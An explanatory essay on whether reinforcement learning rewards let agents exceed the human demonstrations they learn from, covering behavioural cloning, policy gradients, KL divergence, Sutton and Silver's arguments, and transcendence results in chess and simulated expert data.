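# Can reward signals take reinforcement learning agents beyond imitation of human demonstrations?

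## Copying people, learning from reward, and what counts as exceeding

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a computer program to do tasks that require a series of decisions, such as driving a car, playing a video game or solving a maths problem. In imitation learning, the program learns from recordings of someone doing the task. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the task and receives a number, the reward, that scores the attempt. Engineers often use both on the same system, and they usually train language models with imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards.

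How good the resulting agent can get is disputed. In the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) write that an imitator is by design not generally meant to outperform its expert, though they list some exceptions. A reward need not refer to the expert, so it does not appear to limit the learner to the expert's level. Whether copying has a ceiling that reward lacks depends on what each training rule pushes a program to do, and on whose performance the program has to exceed.

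### The two training rules

Both methods share a vocabulary. The state, s, is what the program observes at a given step, such as a camera image or a chess position. The action, a, is what it does next. A policy, π, is the rule, now usually a neural network, that gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions an expert took in them. "Expert" here means whoever supplied the recording, regardless of skill. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt, often with each later reward counted slightly less than the one before. Murphy (2025), in the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning*, states the goal of the subject as finding the policy with the highest expected return.

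Language models fit the same scheme. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) write the probability of a whole answer as the product of its token probabilities, so one can also treat the answer as a single action. A demonstration is a prompt with an answer, usually written by a person but sometimes by a stronger model.

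The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. It adjusts the policy to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = − Σ log π(a|s)

The sum runs over every situation and action in the recordings. If the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.5, that step adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. Training therefore raises the probability of whatever the expert did and lowers the total probability of the alternatives. The loss does not depend on whether the action was good, so the policy learns to copy blunders in the recordings as well as brilliant moves. When the policy is a pretrained language model and the demonstrations are written answers, the procedure is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SFT shares the weaknesses of cloning.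 It depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations, and small errors can compound once the model drifts into situations the data did not cover. Theorists have derived bounds on that damage for finite data.

Reinforcement learning has many algorithms, and the policy gradient is the one that matters most here. The policy makes its own attempt. For each action it took, the algorithm then moves the network's parameters a small step in the direction

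(reward − baseline) × ∇ log π(a|s)

The last factor, the gradient, is the change in parameters that makes action a more probable in situation s. In a task with many steps, "reward" means the return from that step onwards. The baseline is usually an estimate of the average return from that situation. Suppose attempts from some position average 10 points. If an action led to 14 points, its gradient is multiplied by +4 and the action becomes more likely. If it led to 7, the gradient is multiplied by −3 and the action becomes less likely. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise in the estimate. Murphy shows that it doesn't change the estimate's average direction, because the action probabilities must sum to one.

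Cloning and the policy gradient both use ∇ log π(a|s). Cloning applies it to the expert's actions, all with equal weight, while the policy gradient applies it to the learner's own actions, weighted by the outcome. Jiang and colleagues rewrite SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning, in which the reward is zero unless the model's output exactly equals the stored answer. If it does, the reward is one divided by the probability the model gave that answer. The algebra is correct, but the reward is odd because a right answer in different words gets nothing.

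A policy gradient can only reinforce actions that the policy tries, so it can't teach the policy a winning move that never comes up. A cloned policy is shown the move in demonstrations. However, the objective used to train a cloned policy differs from the one used to evaluate it. *Select and Improve* (2026), which presents both objectives for language models, notes that models are mainly tested on the reinforcement learning objective, the average reward of their answers.

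### KL divergence and its two directions

To say how close a copy is to the original one needs a measure of distance between policies. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two actions, where one policy takes the first action with probability p and the other takes it with probability q, it is

KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. It is also lopsided, since swapping the policies changes the value. Imagine an expert driver who passes an obstacle on the left 80% of the time and on the right 20% of the time, and three learners:

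| Learner (left / right) | Forward: KL(expert‖learner) | Reverse: KL(learner‖expert) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| 100% / 0% | infinite | 0.22 |

By the forward measure the even-handed learner is the better copy. By the reverse measure it is the one that almost always goes left. The policy named first does the weighting. Forward KL averages over what the expert does, so it punishes a learner for dropping anything in the expert's repertoire, and *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) gives the general proof that the penalty grows without limit as the learner's probability for such behaviour goes to zero. Reverse KL averages over what the learner does. It punishes actions the expert rarely takes and is lenient about omissions. Researchers call the first "mode-covering" and the second "mode-seeking". (The labels are not entirely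 stable: Zeng and colleagues at one point write "forward" for a divergence with the learner's policy first.)

Behavioural cloning minimises the forward KL divergence. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) shows that the average cloning loss equals this divergence plus a constant that reflects the expert's randomness. In the example, the even-handed learner's forward KL is 0.19 and the constant is 0.50, so its average loss is 0.69.

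The direction of the KL divergence can matter a good deal in practice. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) gives the example of a racing driver who steers around an obstacle by more than one route. If the learner can only express a single bell-shaped spread of steering angles, forward KL will centre it between the routes, where the obstacle is, while reverse KL would settle on one side. The paper's hypothesis is that this mode-seeking behaviour helps imitators, particularly when data are scarce. But reverse KL can also do worse. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small language model learned from a teacher's output probabilities. Switching from forward to reverse KL cut its accuracy on recent news facts from 38% to 11%, likely because reverse KL puts its weight on what the student already produces, and the student was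 not producing the new facts.

Both directions still impose the same ceiling. They reach zero only when learner and expert are identical, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising either one leads to the expert's policy.

KL also appears in reinforcement learning for language models, where developers commonly subtract a penalty, β times KL(policy‖starting policy), to keep the model near where it began. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) gives the known solution, in which the best policy under this objective multiplies each action's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a faithful copy of the 80/20 driver receives a reward of 1 for passing on the right and 0 for passing on the left, and β is 0.5, the share of right-hand passes rises from 20% to about 65%. A reward can therefore turn an expert's minority habit into the learner's main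 one, which faithful copying would not do. But an action with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero.

### Four yardsticks for "exceeding"

People who claim that a program "exceeds its demonstrators" can mean at least four things, and the claims differ enormously in difficulty.

The easiest test of exceeding human demonstrations is to beat the average demonstration, and the next is to beat the best one. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) defines both tests by the true reward for the task. It uses individual recordings rather than people as the standard, which makes the second test harder than it sounds, because a mediocre player's luckiest game may be well above anybody's usual level. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares the model with people instead. A model "transcends" its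 experts if its average reward over a set of test situations is higher than that of every single expert. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps that definition and applies it to groups of specialists with different strengths, such as a cryptographer and a lawyer.

When demonstrators have different strengths, a tougher standard is the best choice that any of them made in each situation. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, define a policy that, in every situation, copies whichever demonstrator would collect the highest return from there on. They prove that this policy is at least as good as every demonstrator everywhere, and they construct an example in which two demonstrators have the same mediocre return but switching between them is optimal. Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023), in *Active Policy Improvement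 from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, call the rule "max-following" and contrast it with the "single-best oracle", their term for the best demonstrator. Following the rule requires knowing which demonstrator would do best from each situation. In both papers the learner gets this information from observed rewards, which recordings of behavior alone do not contain.

The last standard is the best human alive, who may not have contributed any data. Atari video games show how far this standard can be from the others. Researchers long scored game-playing agents on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a fixed human baseline, and called agents above 100% superhuman. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, put the human world records on the same scale. The median record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, then a leading agent, had a median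 score of about 200% against the usual baseline but 4.2% against the records, and it beat the record in 2 of 58 games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) makes the same criticism of later agents that had passed the baseline in all 57 games of the standard set.

Whether an agent exceeds human play depends on how long it is allowed to play, as well as on which human it is compared with. Toromanoff and colleagues note that in easy games such as Atlantis the agent never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to playing time, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute one. The human records took hours of play.

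An invented example puts the four side by side. Three demonstrators each do three tasks, scored out of 100:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Ben | 30 | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| Chloe | 60 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| **Average demonstrator** | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Best demonstrator (Chloe)** | 60 | 60 | 90 | 70 |
| **Best demonstrator on each task** | 90 | 80 | 90 | 87 |
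| **Best human alive on each task** | 98 | 95 | 99 | 97 |
| Agent | 66 | 65 | 64 | 65 |

The agent beats the average demonstrator on every task but fails the other three tests. Its maker could truthfully say that it outscores the best demonstrator on two of the three tasks, but that would make the result sound much better than it is. An agent that copied Ana on task 1, Ben on task 2 and Chloe on task 3 would score 87, higher than any of the three, while doing only things that at least one of them had already done. So outscoring the best demonstrator is not by itself evidence that an agent has discovered something new.

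The table also gives the expected score of plain copying. If each task is a single decision and the three people contribute equally to the data, a perfect clone reproduces the mixture of their behaviour and scores exactly 60 on average. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, under such conditions, a perfect clone that samples from what it learned cannot beat the best expert.

### Task reward and imitation reward

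All four yardsticks use a task reward, which measures how well the learner did the task, regardless of what the expert did. Points in a game and a program's check that a proof is valid are both task rewards. An imitation reward comes from the demonstrations and measures how closely the learner resembles the expert. Examples include the exact-match reward in Jiang and colleagues' rewriting of SFT and the log-probability that the expert would have taken the learner's action.

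A reward for imitating people and a reward for winning can rank the same actions in opposite orders. Suppose that in some chess position, the recorded players choose a winning move 1% of the time and a mediocre move 60% of the time. If the reward is the log-probability of each move, the winning move scores −4.6 and the mediocre move −0.5. If the reward is for winning the game, the winning move scores higher. Policy gradient methods can optimize either reward, so knowing that an agent was trained "with reinforcement learning" isn't enough to know what it was learning to do.

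When a program compares the final number in a model's solution with a stored correct answer, the reward is a task reward, even though a person may well have written that answer. The program checks only whether the number is correct, so any method that reaches it earns full marks. If the program instead compared the model's whole working with a person's, the reward would be an imitation reward.

The dispute comes down to three questions. The first is whether copying has a performance ceiling, and at which of the four yardsticks. The second is whether a task reward raises that ceiling. An agent trained on reward that beats a clone of a few poor recordings does not settle this, because a clone of better recordings might have done as well. The third is whether a reward made from the demonstrations can also raise the ceiling, even though it draws on the same recordings the copying learner had.

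## The case that passing human performance needs a reward

The best-known advocates of learning from reward are Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found modern reinforcement learning, and his former student David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) grant that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but they argue that imitation alone "has not and likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. They want agents to learn mostly from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by acting and seeing what happens.

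They expect experience to produce capabilities "that surpass those possessed by any human", which is the hardest of the four standards to meet. A clone that beats its average demonstrator, or even its best one, therefore does not refute them.

### Why more human data would not be enough

Silver and Sutton begin by arguing that in mathematics, coding and science, most of the high-quality human data has already gone into training or soon will. By high-quality they mean data that can still improve a strong agent. A beginner can learn a lot from amateur chess games but a grandmaster almost nothing, so the stock of useful demonstrations shrinks as the learner improves, even if people keep producing more. Sutton made the same case in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to the business reporter 金 (2026), in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, he added that the data an agent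 collects itself grows with its ability.

Silver and Sutton say that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they cite no measurement. A shortage of human data would explain why a developer would look for another source, but it wouldn't show that there is a limit on what imitation can achieve. Any such limit has to come from the training objective, because even with unlimited recordings, a perfect imitator only matches the people who made them.

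Silver and Sutton argue that if models generate the missing data themselves, any fixed method of generating it will soon fall behind the learner. In Sequoia's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton's business partner Javed asked who decides which synthetic data are good. The host, Sonya Huang, suggested that the training loss determines this, and Javed replied that engineers still have to choose what to generate. His reply is weak, since engineers also choose the tasks and build the checkers in most reinforcement learning, but his question is a good one. If a program tests synthetic solutions and discards the wrong ones, the remaining data carry information about what works, and that information came from an evaluator. Cloning the remaining solutions amounts to a policy gradient with a weight of 1 on every success and 0 on every failure, so it would be odd to credit the result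 to pure imitation.

Behavioural cloning scores a learner on how closely it matches the expert, so it penalises improvements on the expert's choices. Suppose a recorded chess player made a decent move when a much better one was available. A learner that gives the recorded move a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. A stronger learner that gives 0.9 to the better move and 0.05 to the recorded one has a loss of about 3.0, and training will pull it back towards the weaker move. If some of the recorded players found the better move, the clone will still play it, but only about as often as they did.

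Silver and Sutton extend this to whole ways of thinking. They suggest that an agent that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each framework by making hypotheses, running experiments and looking at the results. An agent that cannot do this, they write, "will become an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". Their argument is an intuition and not a proof, because a good enough copy of Newton's contemporaries might also copy their habit of running experiments. But it would still need access to the world to run them, and some way to revise its beliefs afterwards.

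### What a copier cannot tell about its own actions

Sutton's sharpest complaint is that a model that imitates people has no goal. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that a language model learns what a person did in a given situation, but nothing in that setup defines the right thing to say. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can check its beliefs against what happens. In his Shanghai address, he concluded that without a reward a model cannot judge whether its own behaviour was good or bad.

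Patel objected that language models do have a goal, predicting the next token, and that training updates them when a token is unexpected. Sutton replied that predicting a token doesn't change anything in the world, so it isn't a goal in any substantial sense. They disagree partly about what "goal" means. Cloning has an objective, but Sutton is right that this objective contains no information about the consequences of actions.

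He goes too far when he concludes that a model that only copies people cannot tell good from bad at all. Human text contains many judgments, such as book reviews, marked exams and annotated chess games, and a model that learns to predict text learns to predict those judgments too. Patel pointed out that models working through a maths problem often identify a failing approach and start again. But a model that only copies people has no standard for correcting them when they are wrong.

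Many rewards lack it as well. Developers often train language models on the preferences of human raters, who look at an answer and decide how good it seems. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement", since the rater never sees what happens when someone acts on the answer, and they say it usually leads to an "impenetrable ceiling". The agent cannot discover a strategy that the rater undervalues. They want grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. An expert who reads a cake recipe and rates it is prejudging. Someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty is supplying a grounded reward, even though both are human. So the position is narrower than "reward beats imitation". It holds that agents need rewards whose source is not human opinion about the action itself. (Such a reward can still be a bad measure of what people want, as Silver and Sutton acknowledge.)

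Sutton mixes this complaint with another, that today's language models stop learning once they are released. He told Patel that such a model "will not be surprised" by events, because nothing that happens to it changes its weights. That may be a serious defect in an assistant, but it has little to do with a performance ceiling, since a superhuman chess program would still beat everyone if its weights were frozen.

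### A learner that grades its own attempts

Suppose a language model makes eight attempts at a maths problem. A program checks each final answer and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two attempts succeed, so the mean reward is 0.25. If the policy gradient uses that mean as its baseline, each success gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The update favours the two successful attempts over the six failed ones, and the model tries again.

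The weights depend on how well the batch went:

| Successes out of 8 | Mean reward | Weight on each success | Weight on each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 6 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

A lone success gets the most weight, so a good idea that the model has only once can still have a large effect on the next round. (Because the mean includes each attempt's own reward, the average step is only 7/8 as long as it would otherwise be, but its direction is the same.)

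People supply the problem, the checker and perhaps the correct answer, but they don't label each attempt, so one checker can mark as many attempts as the developer can afford to run. Unlike a fixed set of human solutions, the training solutions also improve with the model, because each new batch comes from its current version. Problems on which all eight attempts used to fail start to produce one or two successes, which the model then learns from.

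When all eight attempts succeed, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that batch. The developer then has to find harder problems, so the loop can also run out of useful data unless the tasks get harder as the model improves. Self-play avoids this in chess and Go, because the agent always faces an opponent of its own strength.

Silver and Sutton's main example outside games is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more while working with a program that checks proofs. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It reached silver, as many talented teenagers do, so the result shows that this training method works but not that it surpasses the best people. Language models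 have since won gold, as Patel reminded Sutton. Silver and Sutton's clearest cases of performance beyond any human are board games.

Sutton has also described the reward's contribution more generally. In a talk covered in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he divided discovery into variation, evaluation and selective retention. A generative model produces plenty of variation, and some of its outputs will by chance be better than anything in its training data. But without evaluation, Sutton said, the novelty "flickers away and is lost". This is a stronger argument than the claim that a model trained to copy can never do anything superhuman. Such a model might do so once in ten thousand tries, but without evaluation it can't identify the success and so can't reliably repeat it.

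It also weakens the claim that training needs a reward. Sutton's criticism covers only models that do not evaluate their own output when they run, and he exempts systems that add search or a formal checker. If a frozen clone solves a certain problem on 1% of attempts, then with a reliable checker and a hundred attempts it will deliver a correct solution about 63% of the time. The checker is essential to this gain, but no reward has changed the model's weights. Training on the reward makes the gain permanent and lets the next round build on it.

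AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is on Sutton's list of systems capable of true discovery, but it doesn't fit his theory well. It learned mainly by supervised learning, from structures that scientists had measured in laboratories. Those structures were facts about proteins rather than biologists' guesses, which suggests that the source of the training signal matters more than whether one calls it a reward.

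### Where the first success comes from

A weakness of the loop, shown in the top row of the table, is that the model learns nothing from a batch without a success. A model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts will have at least one success in 90% of batches of eight. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the figure drops to 0.8%. At one in a million, which is still a higher success rate than typing random symbols into a proof checker would achieve, it is 0.0008%.

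Patel based his main objection on this. He argued that pretraining on human text gives a model a prior, a set of reasonable first guesses about how to approach a problem, so the model gets some answers right and reinforcement learning has successes to reinforce. In the arithmetic above, imitation that raises the success rate from one in a million to one in a hundred cuts the average wait for a first success from a million attempts to a hundred. Patel accepted that most future computing power would go into learning from experience, but asked why language models were the wrong place to start.

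Sutton gave two answers. His conceptual answer was that prior knowledge has to be about something, and since nothing in a language model's training defines a right action, the model cannot have prior knowledge of what the right action is. This argument fails once a developer adds a checker, which defines a right answer and makes it possible to count how often the pretrained model finds it. Sutton himself told Patel that people can supply a reinforcement learner with prior knowledge, which it then tests against reward. He also conceded that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He doubted whether the recipe would carry over to the physical world, where an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions rather than just compute them.

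His historical answer is stronger. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that AI methods built on human knowledge help for a while, but general methods that improve with more computing power eventually outperform them. He agreed with Patel that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and scale up afterwards. In practice, he said, it "has always turned out to be bad". He suggested that this is because researchers get attached to the knowledge they put in, but admitted that this explanation was speculation. His favourite example is AlphaZero, which improved on AlphaGo by dropping the human games. But few tasks provide rewards as readily as Go, where every game ends with a winner, so a program gets a reward from the first game even when both sides play at random.

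Sutton also suggests learning itself as a possible source of early reward. He told Patel that an agent's reward should include a component for understanding its environment better. *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026) reports that at a press interview in Shanghai he gave the example of a baby who moves on from a toy once there is nothing more to learn from it. An agent with such a reward would have something to learn from long before it completed any task. But it may still not find a proof of a hard theorem in a reasonable time, and Sutton offered no demonstration that it would.

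By 2026 Sutton had softened his position, telling Sequoia that there was "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that it and learning "should be friends". Javed said developers could pretrain a model as much as they liked, provided it kept learning afterwards. AlphaProof had already started from human proofs. This is all consistent with the claim that passing human performance needs a reward, since a reward can be necessary without being the only thing necessary, but it does remove the suggestion that human data is a bad place to begin.

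### Do people and animals learn by imitation?

Sutton also argues from how children and animals learn. When Patel remarked that children begin by imitating, Sutton replied, "No, of course not." He sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes about, with no examples to copy. He said that squirrels learn without school, and that psychologists recognise basic learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but not for imitation.

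Patel offered speech and schooling as counterexamples, then a better one from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it won't poison anyone. No one could work all of this out alone, so the young have to copy their elders, perhaps with small adjustments. Sutton agreed with the account but called such learning "a small thing on top of" trial and error. Sequoia's hosts tried again with mathematics, which people learn at school and squirrels don't learn. Javed answered that a culture is part of the world an agent experiences, and that the agent should learn from it.

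Sutton's best argument on this subject is that a teacher can tell you that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can show you which muscle movements produce the word. Javed added that if he moved his tongue exactly as Sutton does, a different sound would come out. They are right that learning to speak is not behavioural cloning, which needs a record of the expert's actions in a form the learner can use directly. But a child who keeps trying until the word sounds like her mother's is still imitating, using reinforcement learning with an imitation reward. Young zebra finches do something similar, memorising an adult's song and practising until their own resembles it.

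The muscle argument does not apply to language models, because human text consists of the same tokens a model has to output. Henrich's example of seal hunters supports both sides. Copying explains how each generation catches up with the one before, but to discover the technique and improve it, somebody had to try something different and see whether it worked.

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

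Both men have founded companies on these ideas. Sutton left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's start-up, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Javed, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). They want to build an agent that never stops learning from its own experience. Their long-term target is a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, which Javed calls impossible with current technology. The lab is named after OaK ("Options and Knowledge"), a design in which the agent sets itself subproblems, learns skills that solve them and uses those skills to plan. Sutton said in Shanghai that the design is complete in theory but not yet possible to build, according to *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026).

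Silver's company is the more direct challenge to imitation. Ineffable Intelligence was formed in November 2025, and Silver became a director the following January, according to British company filings cited by Fortune (2026). The British government's Sovereign AI fund (2026), one of its backers, says the company aims to build agents that discover new knowledge beyond the limits of human-generated data. Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that its "superlearner" will use no pretraining or imitation and will learn "in a world built to teach it".

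That last phrase is hard to reconcile with Sutton's views. He told Sequoia that any world that people program will be tiny and wrong compared with the real one, and Javed said that agents should learn their own simulators. So the two leading advocates of learning from experience seem to disagree about where the experience should come from.

Neither company appears to have published results yet. If Ineffable's agent does learn mathematics or language from nothing, Patel's claim that reward needs a human head start will look much weaker. That success would show that an agent can learn without imitation, but it would leave open whether an agent trained only by imitation can pass human performance.

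## The case that a copy can outperform the people it copies

A model trained only to imitate people can outperform each of them. Zhang and colleagues proved when this transcendence can happen and then produced it in chess. They explain it with an old idea about crowds. People who know something about a subject tend to agree on right answers but make different mistakes, so the most common answer is often better than any one person's answers.

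### How a copy becomes a majority vote

When several experts contribute equally to the data, a perfect clone gives each answer the average of the probabilities they gave it, which is why it cannot beat the best of them. The way round this is to change how the model picks an answer once training is over. Language models have a setting called temperature, τ. In the usual procedure, the program raises each answer's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and lower temperatures exaggerate the differences. If one answer has a probability of 2/3 and its only rival 1/3, the favourite rises to 80% at τ = 0.5 and to 99.9% at τ = 0.1. Near zero, the model always gives its most likely answer. (The formula in the paper's proofs is slightly different but has the same limit.)

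The clone's probabilities are the average of the experts', so its most likely answer is the one with the most support among them. Sampling at low temperature therefore amounts to a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that the clone beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if its most likely answers score higher, on average, than the best expert's answers.

Take three experts who each answer two of three questions correctly, with different mistakes:

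| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | wrong | right | right | 2 |
| Expert B | right | wrong | right | 2 |
| Expert C | right | right | wrong | 2 |
| Clone, τ = 1 | right 67% of the time | right 67% of the time | right 67% of the time | 2 on average |
| Clone, τ near 0 | right | right | right | 3 |

Now suppose that all three know the first two answers and believe the same falsehood about the third. Each still scores two, and so does the clone, because it gives the falsehood a probability of 1 at any temperature. The gain disappears even if only A and B share the mistake on question 3 and C's one error is on question 1, because two votes out of three are enough to make the wrong answer win. A vote can also do worse than the best expert, since two people with the same misconception can outvote the only person who knows the answer.

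A model that imitates several experts averages their probabilities, so at low temperature it can choose an answer that is no expert's favourite. If two experts each give the right answer 45% of the time, but give different wrong answers the other 55%, the right answer averages 45% and each wrong one 27.5%. A clone can also outperform a single expert. If she faces questions with four options, guesses at random 80% of the time and otherwise answers correctly, she is right 40% of the time and picks each wrong option 20% of the time, so a clone at low temperature would be right every time. This example assumes that her mistakes are random guesses, and real people's mistakes are rarely that random.

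Low-temperature sampling can therefore pass the second of the four yardsticks, the best demonstrator. It cannot beat the best choice that any demonstrator made in each situation, because in situations the data cover, the most likely answer is always one that somebody gave. Zhang and colleagues write that their result is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. The gain also comes from a sampling rule added after training, and the cloning loss still favours a model that reproduces every mistake as often as the demonstrators made it. (A reward equal to the expert's log-probability would favour the same most likely answer.) But nobody had to score an answer to get the gain, which counts against the claim that exceeding people needs a reward.

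### Chess programs trained on weak players

To test the theorem, Zhang and colleagues trained ChessFormer, a small network with 50 million parameters, on games from the chess site Lichess. It learned to predict the next character in the text of each game, which included the result but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The team trained three versions, using only games by players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. Each version played 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

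At a temperature of 0.001, the version capped at 1,000 reached a rating of about 1,450, and the version capped at 1,300 reached about 1,500. The first gain is large, since a player rated 450 above an opponent can expect to take about 93% of the points in their games. At a temperature of 1, neither version passed its cap.

The team then used Stockfish to judge the moves that the version capped at 1,000 would make at three temperatures, in positions from 100 of its games:

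| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Picks Stockfish's first choice | Picks one of Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The average gain in winning chances is only about two percentage points, but in some positions it is over five. This unevenness fits the theory. A weak player may play sensibly for thirty moves and then blunder. Different players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes most blunders.

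ChessFormer 1500 played at about the level of the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in the games. They measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a million games, and found that the variety fell as the rating cap rose. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated one with random errors added, but that the difference between a 1,500-rated player and a 2,000-rated one is more than random errors.

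This may be right, but three datasets are not many, and the measurement mostly misses the middle of the game, where positions seldom recur. All three versions finished near 1,500, so a simpler possibility is that a network of this size can't play better than that without seeing the board.

An older set of chess programs gives some support to this second explanation. CSSLab (2020), a research group at the University of Toronto, released nine networks called Maia that predict human moves, one for each rating level from 1,100 to 1,900. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, each plays above the level it learned from because it makes the average move of players at that level, which is like facing "a committee". If copies of 1,500- and 1,900-rated players also benefit from this averaging, a lack of diversity cannot be the only reason that ChessFormer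 1500 did not.

Both projects produced models stronger than their best demonstrator, or close to it in Maia's case, where the comparison is with a rating band. Both are still far weaker than the best living player, since a rating of 1,500 is about a thousand points below a grandmaster's.

### Experts who write about what they know

Voting fails on the many misconceptions that people share. Abreu and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the chess paper, used simulations to study how copying might still succeed. They invented a world of people and places, gave simulated experts a mix of true and false beliefs about it, and fine-tuned language models on paragraphs the experts wrote.

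The first experiment reproduced the voting result. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts, a model trained on data from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero, but stayed close to the experts' level at a temperature of 1.

Abreu and colleagues then considered experts who write mostly about their own subjects. Imagine a lawyer who gets 90% of legal questions right and 10% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer with the opposite record. Each averages 50%. If each writes half of the text on both subjects, a clone also averages 50%. But if the lawyer writes 80% of the text on law, and the cryptographer 80% of the text on cryptography, the clone is right 74% of the time on both, even at a temperature of 1. The ceiling on plain copying therefore depends on every expert contributing equally to every topic, which is not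 how people write. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence without sharpening requires the one who writes more on a topic to be, on average, the one who is better at it.

In their simulation, each expert knew just 1% or 10% of the facts, yet with enough experts the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. That matches but does not exceed the third yardstick, the best demonstrator on each question. Within any one subject, the copy is no better than its specialist, but it can beat the best human alive in breadth, because no one person knows as much as a good lawyer, a good cryptographer and a Dostoevsky scholar combined.

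Finally, they asked the model questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know where a fictional author was born, and another who is mayor of that town, but neither can name the mayor of the author's birthplace. The model learned the single facts and 80,000 examples of two-step facts that each lay within one expert's knowledge. It correctly answered 34% of the questions that needed two experts, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Varied phrasing in the training text raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

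Here a copy does pass the third yardstick, measured by correct answers. The achievement is modest, since either expert could have answered after a short conversation with the other. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", where a model comes up with an ability that none of its sources had. Silver and Sutton think agents can get that kind of ability only from experience.

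### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) makes the bolder argument that a model trained on human text needs more than human intelligence to do its job. Yudkowsky imagines a list somewhere on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever wrote a line such as "8,633, 89, 97" picked two primes and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict 89. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying is still easy, but factoring is so hard that much of the world's encryption has relied on it.

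Ordinary text has the same asymmetry. Scientists run an experiment and write down what happened, while the model has to predict the result from the paragraphs before it. An author may spend hours on a verse that the model must predict word by word. In each case the writer had something that isn't on the page, such as the chosen primes, the laboratory or the time. Behavioural cloning trains a model to match the writer's choices using only what is on the page, and doing that perfectly can take more skill than the writer had.

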